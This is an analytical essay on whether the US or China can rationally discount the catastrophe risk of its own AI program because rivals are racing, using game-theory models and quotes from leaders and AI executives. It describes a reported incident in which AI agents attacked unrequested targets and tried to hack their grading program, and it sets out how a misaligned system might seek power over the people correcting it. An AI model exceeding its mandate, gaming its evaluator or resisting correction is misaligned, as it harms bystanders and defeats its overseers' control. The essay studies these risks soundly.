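# Is a State Right to Discount the Risk of Its Own AI Program Because Rivals Are Racing?

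## What is being discounted, and what would make it a mistake

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people who build the technology, and some of those who govern it, accept that a sufficiently capable system could cause a global catastrophe. Leaders who accept this still often give little weight to the danger that comes from their own country. They reason that rivals will build the technology anyway, so holding back would sacrifice a great deal and protect nobody. That may be a sensible response to competition, or it may be an error of judgment that competition makes easy to tolerate. Telling which takes some care, because "discounting" a risk can mean different things, and a reason that justifies one kind of discount may not justify another.

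### The risk from a state's own program

Own-program risk is the chance that a state's own AI development causes a global catastrophe, by accident or through loss of control. "Own" has to include private companies under the state's law, since companies build most of the leading models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. A government therefore controls its own program mostly through what it permits, funds and requires.

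Loss of control is the less familiar half of the definition. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, define it as a situation in which people can no longer meaningfully constrain an AI system, even if it starts to act in ways they did not intend. They are writing about artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that such a system would be useful to a military largely because it could pursue goals by itself. Its makers would have to specify those goals adequately, which is hard, and even if they managed it, training might leave the system with a somewhat different version of the goals. Because power helps with almost any goal, a capable system with a slightly wrong one might seek power over the people trying to correct it, and they could then be unable to fix what began as a small mistake.

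*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state in an AI race may lose to its rival or set off a war, as in earlier arms races, and that loss of control is a new danger. A leader can worry a great deal about defeat and war while hardly thinking about loss of control.

Nobody has seen a catastrophe of this kind. The case for taking it seriously rests on arguments like the one above, expert opinion, and a growing number of incidents in which existing models behaved unpredictably. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites that statement and survey data from more than 2,700 researchers. Depending on the survey question,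 between 38% and 51% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Median forecasts for human extinction are lower, often around 5%. These are opinions about an unprecedented event, so they give a rough range at best.

Governments have begun to write this possibility into their rules. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The same article notes that the Shanghai AI Lab requires models to be tested for extreme-risk capabilities before release. The Trump administration at first gave AI companies a fairly free hand, but in June 2026 it issued two directives that Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads as a turn towards caution. Both directives also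 call for faster adoption of advanced AI, which shows that a government can favor caution and speed at once.

American models lead Chinese ones by some months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, close to the seven-month average that the research group Epoch AI has measured since 2023. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the top American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. By late November, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expected the time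 between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if American chip rules cut off all its overseas computing power.

### Three things a discount can mean

One way a leader can discount the risk is to believe that the accident is unlikely. For example, a minister might put the chance of disaster at one in a million because he trusts the country's engineers to catch any dangerous fault before release. This belief is about the state's own laboratories and the difficulty of the technical problem. If the minister is right, the program would be just as safe if no other country had one.

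The second meaning is the inevitability argument, the belief that a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway. A senator might note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, and conclude that an American halt would leave the world in as much danger as before. The senator may think the American program very dangerous, and may even accept the gloomier survey figures, but denies that stopping the program would help.

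The relevant quantity is the program's marginal contribution to risk, which is the total risk if the state proceeds minus the total risk if it does not. This can be far smaller than the program's own risk. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If a rival would certainly build the same system with the same chance of disaster, and only the first such system matters, the program adds nothing to the total risk. If no rival would build one, it adds the full 10%. Between those two cases, the added risk depends on what rivals would do and how carefully they would do it.

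Another discount concerns values more than forecasts. A leader may care less about a loss that would fall on everyone than about one that leaves a rival ahead. In "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, President Trump ranks outcomes by who comes first and doesn't mention the one in which everybody loses. A slogan is thin evidence of how a president would weigh a real choice, but it illustrates the attitude. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains, which means judging an outcome by how one fares against a rival instead of in absolute terms. Taken to the limit, it would make a catastrophe that ruined both countries equally look like a draw, even though the people killed in each country would lose just as much as if the rival had been spared.

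Hardly anyone would defend the limit case. A milder version, which treats human extinction and subjection to a rival as equally bad because either would end the state, is easier to defend. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance that building it ends in a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds the system instead and then either loses control or gains a decisive military advantage. A state that puts its own survival above everything counts either Chinese outcome as the worst case, so it builds because 10% is the lower risk.

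The comparison changes once the two parts of the 20% are separated. For illustration, this paragraph assumes that China would run the same 10% chance of losing control as the United States. The chance of a loss of control is then 2% if the United States holds back (a tenth of 20%) and 10% if it builds. Building halves the chance of the worst case for the American state but makes the worst case for humanity five times as likely. The American program adds eight percentage points to the risk of losing control, which is most of its own 10% risk.

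The imagined leader in this example does not think an accident especially unlikely, and puts the chance of a Chinese system at only 20%. The decision depends entirely on treating a loss shared by all of humanity as no worse than a defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said that slavery under the Nazis would be better than running the chance of ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman call that position extreme, and few governments have shown signs of sharing it. But a leader could think loss of control worse than defeat without going as far as Compton. Roussel and colleagues allow for such views in their model of an AI race by letting the cost of an uncontrolled system exceed the value of a safe victory. They note that without this allowance, the model would treat loss of control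 as no worse than subordination to the other side.

### Two kinds of race

How far a rival's conduct is fixed in advance depends on the kind of contest the two sides are in. Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, describe the main possibilities.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Reassurance is useless here because a state that knew its rival had stopped would still race for an easy win.

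In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. The game is also called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who will each leave to chase a hare if they suspect the others will. Suspicion is enough to start the race and keep it going, so a credible reason to expect restraint could end it.

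Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If building the system risks war, loss of control and the collapse of the builder's own political order, they reason, then a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would not want to build it. That conclusion depends on how heavily states weigh those dangers, as Roussel and colleagues show with a model. If leaders think the harm from an uncontrolled system is small compared with the advantage of winning, the model predicts a race that neither side will leave. As the perceived harm increases, the race can become a trust dilemma, and when it is high enough, each side pauses whatever the other does. Under some conditions, the model instead predicts that the leading state pauses and the trailing state uses the pause to overtake it.

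The different kinds of discount can affect one another. A leader who cares little about a shared catastrophe helps create a contest in which rivals really will go ahead regardless. And since states act on the danger they perceive, two governments that both underrate it could end up in a prisoner's dilemma that better information would remove.

### When a discount is a bias

A discount is a bias if it rests on probabilities that the evidence does not support, or if it leaves out effects of the state's own choice. It is rational if the risk from the state's own program still deserves so little weight after the leader's probabilities are replaced with defensible ones and any overlooked consequences are added.

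The evidence about AI catastrophe seldom supports a single probability, so the test should not assume one. A leader who puts the chance of losing control at 2% disagrees with many researchers, but a survey cannot show that the leader is wrong. But the minister's estimate of one in a million is tens of thousands of times lower than the median forecast for extinction, and the minister needs a far stronger argument for it than confidence in the country's engineers.

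Omitted effects are harder to spot, because the inevitability argument can lead people to treat rivals' pace as fixed. Chinese progress, for example, depends partly on American progress. Some Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reported that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, and one unnamed source attributed the delay partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation. If the source is right, faster American progress gives Chinese developers better models to learn from, at least when the safeguards fail. A state's choice might also change what its rivals expect of it, what rules other countries adopt, or how much care its own companies take.

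Critics of the race can also fail this test. A campaigner who says that stopping the American program would remove all of its risk from the world omits an effect, because someone else may build the system instead. The campaigner confuses own-program risk with marginal contribution.

The test does not examine the leader's values. A leader with accurate probabilities and a full list of consequences might still prefer a 10% chance of universal ruin to a 20% chance of either ruin or subjection. That leader is not biased in the sense used here, though others may find the preference appalling and may have good moral grounds for saying so. But leaders concerned with relative gains usually also hold factual beliefs, for instance that a rival's lead would be decisive or that the winner could control what it had built, and evidence can count against those beliefs.

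A leader can also be right about one kind of discount and wrong about another. Suppose a president correctly judges that China would reach the same dangerous system within a year of the United States, but also believes, against the evidence, that American laboratories are almost certain to keep control of it. More accurate accident figures would correct the second belief without changing the first. The president might still discount the American program's risk, but the only basis for doing so would be what China would do.

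## The case for discounting: rivals will build it anyway

Politicians usually make the inevitability argument in a sentence or two, often in answer to a reporter. Written out in full, it runs like this:

1. Rivals are able to build the technology.
2. They will not stop if this state stops.
3. Stopping would therefore remove little of the total risk.
4. Coming second would be a grave loss in itself.

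If all of that is true, the state should go ahead, and the danger from its own program should count for little in the decision.

Whether rivals can build a system depends on their chips, engineers, money and know-how. Whether they would stop is also a question of fact, but it is harder to answer because the situation has never come up. Even if rivals can build the system and wouldn't stop, it doesn't follow that the state would remove little risk by stopping. That would also require the rival's system to be about as dangerous as the state's own, and the delay before it arrived to be of no use. It also depends on whether a second dangerous program adds to the risk of the first or only replaces it.

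The fear of coming second rests on both facts and values. How long a rival's lead would last is a factual question, and it might last forever or disappear within a year. But evidence can't settle how bad it would be to live under a rival's dominance, or how that compares with a catastrophe that spares nobody. The fear is reasonable enough that opponents of the race share some of it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay against racing, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) recalls what happened to countries outside Europe in the 19th century when they faced industrialized opponents without having industrialized themselves.

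A leader who believes only that stopping would achieve little has no strong reason either to stop or to hurry. Fear of a rival's victory is a reason to hurry, and it can be enough by itself. In Katzke and Futerman's example, it leads an imagined leader to build superintelligence even though China probably wouldn't.

### What American leaders have said

In May 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, a New York Times podcast, asked the vice president whether the American government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. In a machine-made transcript of the interview, he worries aloud about the arms race: "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", leaving everyone "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI"? (The PRC is the People's Republic of China.)

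Douthat's question already supposed that something was going wrong, and Vance did not dismiss that. He had just said that the world might wake up very soon to find that cybersecurity no longer existed. He hesitated because of what China might do, but he raised this as a question. That makes his argument harder to refute than a flat prediction, because a fair chance that China would carry on may be enough to make a pause look reckless. But the obvious next step for him is then to find out whether China would pause and what it would want in return.

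President Trump was more definite when a reporter asked him on September 13, 2026, whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. The head of Anthropic had called for a slowdown the day before. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, Trump replied that the United States is ahead of China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that the government could put up guardrails, but said that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" and suggested that winning would help deal with the risks.

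Those remarks contain several different reasons for giving the risk little weight. The talk of winning matters only if the feared events might happen, and then much depends on whether the winner would be better placed to prevent them. Trump offered that idea in passing, but more careful writers have built a strategy on it.

House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke about AI several times that week, arguing first against regulation and then against a moratorium. On CNN he warned that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). The Associated Press reported the same day that he acknowledged the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". Two days later, he ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge, and added that companies could regulate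 themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

If every American company chose to slow down, China would catch up just as fast as it would under a law that slowed them by the same amount, so worry about China isn't a reason to prefer a voluntary slowdown to a legal one. Johnson could reply that companies would reverse a voluntary slowdown more quickly than Congress would repeal a bad law. That may be true, but it is a point about government that has little to do with China.

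The argument is also much stronger against a moratorium than against regulation in general. A long enough moratorium would use up the whole American lead, while a testing requirement might shorten it by a few weeks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. His figures are rough, but the estimate would have to be many times too low before such rules gave China the lead.

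### How Amodei narrowed the argument

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading American developer Anthropic, gives reasons for what the politicians mostly assert. He knows the technology well and has a large stake in concluding that companies like his should keep going. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He argued that if one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

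Amodei saw no way to talk rival countries out of building AI, because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. If that value were irresistible, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, while a lack of enforcement fits a trust dilemma, which better inspection methods could end. Amodei did not separate these obstacles, and a reader who accepts only his point about enforcement has a reason to work on enforcement.

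His remedy in January was also in tension with his talk of inevitability. He wanted democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them. He thought this would slow autocracies down for a few years, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. But if export controls can delay rivals by years, the technology is not simply within everyone's reach. The recipe may be simple, but it requires a great many chips, and the United States has some control over who gets them. Moonshot's reported worries about losing its overseas computing power also suggest that access to chips matters. How soon rivals can build a dangerous system depends partly on American policy, so an American leader can't treat the date as fixed.

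By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had attacked computer targets that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

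His answer was pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability gains without halting development. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. The other two measures depended on other companies and on governments.

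Amodei changed his position because he came to think that researchers could make better use of extra time. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available that year. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he now believes that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

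This weakens the inevitability argument. If researchers can use a delay to make such systems much safer, then slowing down can reduce the total risk even though somebody builds the technology in the end. Supporters of the argument tend to overlook this when they compare a world in which the state builds the system with one in which a rival builds the same system a little later. For the delay to help, either the state that slowed down must still finish first, or the rival must adopt what the state's researchers have learned. Amodei plans for the first case, since he wants the extra time without giving up the American lead.

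*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely.

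Of the three reasons, only the fear of authoritarian states has much to do with rivals. The other two would count against a pause even if there were only one AI developer. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. That promise is hard to reconcile with a strict inevitability argument, because rivals would presumably go on building the unsafe system and Anthropic's withdrawal would save nobody. He may think that withdrawing would influence others, or that some things are wrong to build even if others are building them. Either way, he accepts a consideration that the four steps leave out.

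In the same essay he argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, rather than being fixed. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds the technology, and one program can't be treated as a substitute for another. A careful developer then has a reason to stay ahead, while a careless one could reduce the danger by dropping out.

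### The same reasoning inside companies

Companies use the inevitability argument about one another. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. There is a real case for such changes, because a company bound by a strict promise could have to pause while less careful competitors continued. But the changes also weaken the promise under competitive pressure, when it is most needed.

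Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that precautions are expensive. A developer has to pay for monitoring during training and sometimes delay when a situation looks risky, which it can afford only with a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up, and the companies would take more risks because none of them would have any slack. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent. He also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, so he discounts the risk of an accident as well as the value of stopping.

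Decker's mechanism is plausible, but it works only if the developer actually uses its lead to take precautions. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behavior that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use up its lead on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. CA23 thinks this strategy is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead seems likely to be less than a month.

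The United States as a whole has more time than that, since it leads China by seven or eight months. But it can use that time only if its companies slow down together. If one American developer waits alone, another will overtake it long before China catches up.

For that reason, a government can't simply borrow its companies' argument. Anthropic can reasonably take OpenAI's conduct as given because it has no power to stop OpenAI, but a president can sign a law that binds them both. Amodei allows for this difference when he says that a common legal framework should manage the race among companies in the democracies, though he insists that the race with the autocracies goes on.

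### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

Scott Alexander made the most careful version of this argument in autumn 2026, in an essay called "Against SURA" (Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness). *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition of SURA as the view that companies, employees and countries that take the danger seriously must stop contributing to it, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Companies would have to stop development, and employees would have to resign. A country would have to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not it expected others to continue. Alexander's example is a future United States that has become convinced of the danger while China keeps racing.

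Alexander would prefer a pause to a race. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which he says that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree to a mutual pause. His second choice is for the most "alignment-pilled" companies, those that take the problem of controlling AI most seriously, to work out a pause among themselves. He disagrees with the advocates of SURA about what careful developers should do if both of these fail.

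Mowshowitz disagrees with much of Alexander's essay but sets out its reasoning. Alexander calls the effort to get a global pause Plan A and puts nearly everything else under Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones in which the race continued and went well. The race is more likely to go well if the people in front are worried about alignment. If those people stop or resign, they may slightly improve the chances of a global pause, though Alexander doubts even that, but they leave the front of the race to people who worry less.

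In Plan C, as Vitalik describes it, the careful companies build the powerful system as far ahead of everyone else as they can. They then work on making it safe and release it "at the last possible moment" before the less careful companies overtake them.

A careful developer could reduce risk by staying in the race. Suppose it finishes a dangerous system in January and a careless developer will finish a similar one in August. If the careful developer had dropped out, the world would get the careless system in August with hardly any testing. If it stays in and delays release until August, it has seven months to find and correct faults, and the world gets a much safer system at about the same date. The careful program would then reduce the total risk, which is a bolder claim than the usual inevitability argument that the state's program adds little risk.

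The argument holds only if the careful developer actually waits, despite pressure from investors and officials to release. Seven months must also be long enough to fix the faults, and the system must stay under control inside the laboratory during that time. The careless developer must not be speeding up by copying the careful one.

Even then, the careless developer finishes its own system in August. If that system can cause a catastrophe by itself, the existence of a safer one does not remove the danger. Plan C works best if only the first system matters, or if the first developer can use its system to protect the world from later ones. According to CA23, Anthropic is gambling on something like this, a "pivotal act" that settles the matter for good.

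Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's point that much of humanity's chance of survival may lie in futures without a global pause, and calls it his strongest. He doubts that it determines what any particular person or company should do, since an action that helps to bring about a pause may also help in futures without one. He also thinks it is wrong to build a thing that might kill everyone, whatever the calculation. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of pause and that a company could stop first and resume if others did not follow.

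Alexander's argument applies only to the more careful side, which is its most awkward feature for a state. To use it, a government has to show that its own developers take more precautions than the rival's, and that they will use their lead to work on safety when the time comes. Saying that China will build the technology anyway shows neither. Vitalik complains that Alexander's plan ends up much like the openly nationalist one, because in both, people who think they are the good guys accelerate. The complaint is unfair to Alexander's intentions, but it rightly warns that nationalists will find his conclusion convenient too.

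### What the argument does not claim

A person can accept this argument without believing that the risk is zero. Amodei calls AI misalignment a real risk with a measurable probability, and Alexander would hardly want a global pause if he thought there was nothing to fear. The four steps don't include the size of the danger from the state's own program. A minister who responds to a question about the safety of the country's laboratories by saying that China is close behind may have given a good reason for accepting a risk without addressing how large it is.

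The argument covers only the case in which one side stops and the other does not. A working agreement would change that, so the argument does not show that agreements are worthless. Even Johnson, who rejected both a moratorium and an international agency to regulate AI, expected Trump and Xi to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another". The campaign group Pause AI, in a passage that Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, says it is mainly asking for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. The objection that "they won't stop if we do" does not address that proposal. A leader might still doubt that China would sign such a treaty, or that anyone could enforce it, and those doubts deserve an answer.

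## How much risk one program adds when others are building too

The third step of the inevitability argument is that the total risk would fall only a little if one state stopped. The size of the drop depends on how dangerous each program is and how the dangers combine. The short calculations below show this with illustrative numbers, because nobody knows the real ones and builders may misjudge their own. For now, the calculations also assume that the rival's program continues unchanged whatever this state does.

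### Two programs that can each go wrong

Let p be the probability that the state's own program causes a catastrophe, and q the probability that the rival's does. The independent-programs model assumes that either program can cause a catastrophe by itself, and that a fault in one doesn't change the probability of a fault in the other. Catastrophe is avoided only if both programs are safe, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If the state stops, the total risk is q. The difference, p(1 − q), is the risk the state's program adds.

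Suppose each program carries an independent 10% risk of ruining the world. The chance that both turn out safe is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If the state stops, the total risk falls to 10%. Its program therefore adds nine percentage points, nine-tenths of its own risk. The other tenth covers the cases in which the rival's program would have ruined the world anyway.

This calculation supports a large discount only if the rival is very dangerous. If q is 50%, the state's program still adds five percentage points of risk, and its contribution falls to one point only when q reaches 90%. A leader who believed a rival was that dangerous would presumably be doing everything possible to stop it, rather than using the danger as a reason to worry less about the state's own program.

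Several rivals together can reduce the risk the state adds by more than one rival could, since q is then the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Most of those programs are presumably nowhere near the frontier. But even if the state and five rivals each had a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the state would still add about six percentage points, more than half of its own risk.

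Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies in which a catastrophe at any one destroys what all three have at stake. When they race, the total risk is 75%, a figure Gan borrows from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the top of a range. If each company is equally risky, each alone has about a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one shut down and the other two raced on as before, the total risk would drop to about 60%. That 15-point reduction is well under half of the company's own risk, because the other two could still cause a catastrophe, but it is a large reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe.

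Using the same model, Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, even though the company's rivals partly slow down in response. Gan looks at the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable would lengthen that period from 18 months to 69, giving safety research time to build up, and would lower the total risk to 6%. A rule that could delay development by at most a year would lower it to 47%.

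### When only the first system counts

In the first-finisher model, the program that finishes second can do no harm. If the state races, it finishes first with probability w, and the total risk is wp + (1 − w)q. If it stays out, the rival is certain to finish first, and the total risk is q. Racing therefore changes the total risk by w(p − q).

The risk the state adds depends on how much more or less dangerous its program is than the rival's. If they are equally dangerous, the state adds nothing, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. If the state is the more careful builder, racing lowers the total risk. With w = 0.7, p = 10% and q = 20%, the state's program contributes 7 percentage points of risk and the rival's contributes 6. The total is 13%, compared with 20% if the state had stayed out. This is the arithmetic behind Scott Alexander's hope that careful developers will stay in front.

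If the two risks are swapped, so that p = 20% and q = 10%, the same calculation counts against racing, because racing raises the total risk from 10% to 17%.

People who count only the first system usually assume that its owner could use it to stop everyone else, or to protect the world from whatever they built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner would get that kind of dominance. They also argue that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways and at different stages, some of them long after the first AGI, so a later system could cause one even if the first was safe. Roussel and colleagues' model ends the race as soon as one state succeeds, but they concede that the loser might still build its own system and that this would change the odds of losing control.

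With China seven or eight months behind, a second program would probably finish within a year of the first unless someone stopped it. The first-finisher model applies only if the winner can and will stop its rivals. A government that relies on this model should be able to explain how it plans to do that.

### What the hurry costs

The drop from 20% to 13% assumed that competition left both programs as safe as before. But the state and its rival would each have less need to rush without the other. Race pressure is the extra risk that comes from cutting safety work to finish sooner. Racing lowered the total risk by seven points here, so race pressure that adds more than seven points would reverse the result. If the contest pushed p from 10% to 16% and q from 20% to 30%, the total would be 20.2%, slightly worse than the 20% risk if the rival built alone.

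Race pressure adds even more risk in the independent-programs model. If competing raises the risk of each of the two programs from 10% to 15%, the total risk is almost 28%. If the state had stayed out, the total would have been 10%. The state's decision to race therefore adds nearly 18 points, more than its own program's 15% risk, because it also makes the rival's program more dangerous.

The argument for taking race pressure seriously is mostly about incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. It adds that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is still limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

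Some experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but it added to the player's risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The paper combines the results with a model of the game and concludes that unsafe play can result from early momentum, the opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. Because players bore the risk alone, the experiment doesn't test how people treat a danger they share with their opponent, and its participants weren't running a country. It makes race pressure more believable but doesn't provide the figure needed for the calculations above.

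### One flaw in two programs

The two programs' faults may be related, although the analysis so far has treated them as unrelated. American and Chinese developers use broadly similar methods, and if those methods tend to produce systems that seek power, both programs could fail for the same reason.

In general, the state's program adds p(1 − c) to the total risk, where c is the chance that the rival's program would fail given that the state's would. When the faults are unrelated, c equals q, so if p and q are both 10%, the state adds nine percentage points. It adds five if half of the flaws that would make its program fail would also make the rival's fail, and nothing if all of them would.

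Overlap between the two programs' risks supports the inevitability argument better than the rival's recklessness does. The rival's program could carry only the same 10% risk as the state's, and the state's program would still add close to zero risk, provided that both programs would lead to disaster in the same cases.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms advancing a technology that causes a disaster if it crosses an unknown threshold. The threshold is the same for both firms, and only the leader's position matters. In this model, a firm adds risk only by taking the technology further than its rival would have, so it adds none if the rival would have reached the same point anyway.

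How far the rival goes is also part of the problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit beyond which neither will go, provided the danger eventually outweighs the gain from pulling ahead. If the firms learn this too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to states. If it does, a rival that seems unstoppable may not have been able to see anyone else stop.

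The excuse of shared failure also leaves out timing. If the same flaw would ruin the world whoever built the system, a state that is eight months ahead brings the disaster forward by eight months, and somebody might have found the flaw in that time. A single discovery could fix a shared flaw in both programs, so the more a leader believes in shared failure, the more useful a delay could be.

*Racing to Ruin* leaves out timing, because its danger depends on how far the technology goes and not on how fast. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes it. In that model, a safety threshold rises steadily as control research and institutional preparedness advance, and the chance of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of the threshold. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are stable in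 between. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader moves a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then waits until either the threshold or its rival draws level. The leader doesn't need the follower's cooperation to do this, because waiting is in its own interest when its lead over the threshold exposes it to disaster.

### The price of coming second

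The calculations so far include only catastrophes and leave out the fear of a rival's victory. Let d be how bad it would be for a rival to finish first safely, as a fraction of how bad a catastrophe would be. It ranges from 0, for someone who doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for someone who sees defeat as being as bad as the end of the world, as the imagined leader in Katzke and Futerman's example does.

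In the independent-programs model, a state that stays out faces a catastrophe with probability q and a safe rival victory with probability 1 − q. Its expected cost is q + d(1 − q). A state that races faces a catastrophe with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). It loses safely only if both programs are safe and the rival finishes first, which has probability (1 − w)(1 − p)(1 − q). Racing therefore costs less only when the protection it gives against defeat outweighs the catastrophe risk it adds:

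d(1 − q)[1 − (1 − w)(1 − p)] > p(1 − q)

The factor (1 − q) cancels from both sides. Racing is worthwhile only if d is greater than p / [1 − (1 − w)(1 − p)]. With p = 10% and w = 0.7, the threshold is 0.10 / 0.73, or about 0.14.

The rival's risk drops out of the answer because, if the rival's program is going to destroy the world, nothing the state does with its own program makes any difference. The state's decision matters only if the rival's program turns out to be safe, and in that case the state is running a 10% risk of catastrophe purely to avoid losing. So when a politician says America must race because China is reckless, the conclusion doesn't follow in this model, where the argument for racing depends on the fear of losing.

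If the catastrophe killed everyone and lives were all that mattered, a safe Chinese victory would have to be as bad as more than a billion deaths to reach the 0.14 threshold. For a government that counted only American lives, the figure would be over 45 million. Freedom matters too, and many people would consider losing it worse than either number of deaths.

The threshold for d also depends on the state's chance of winning. If the state is certain to finish first, d only has to exceed p, which is 0.10. The threshold rises to 0.18 at even odds and to 0.36 with a one-in-five chance. A state that is certain to lose would have to consider defeat as bad as catastrophe, because its program adds danger and brings no benefit.

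The threshold for d also changes with p. If the state's own program carries a 30% risk and still has a 70% chance of finishing first, d must exceed 0.38.

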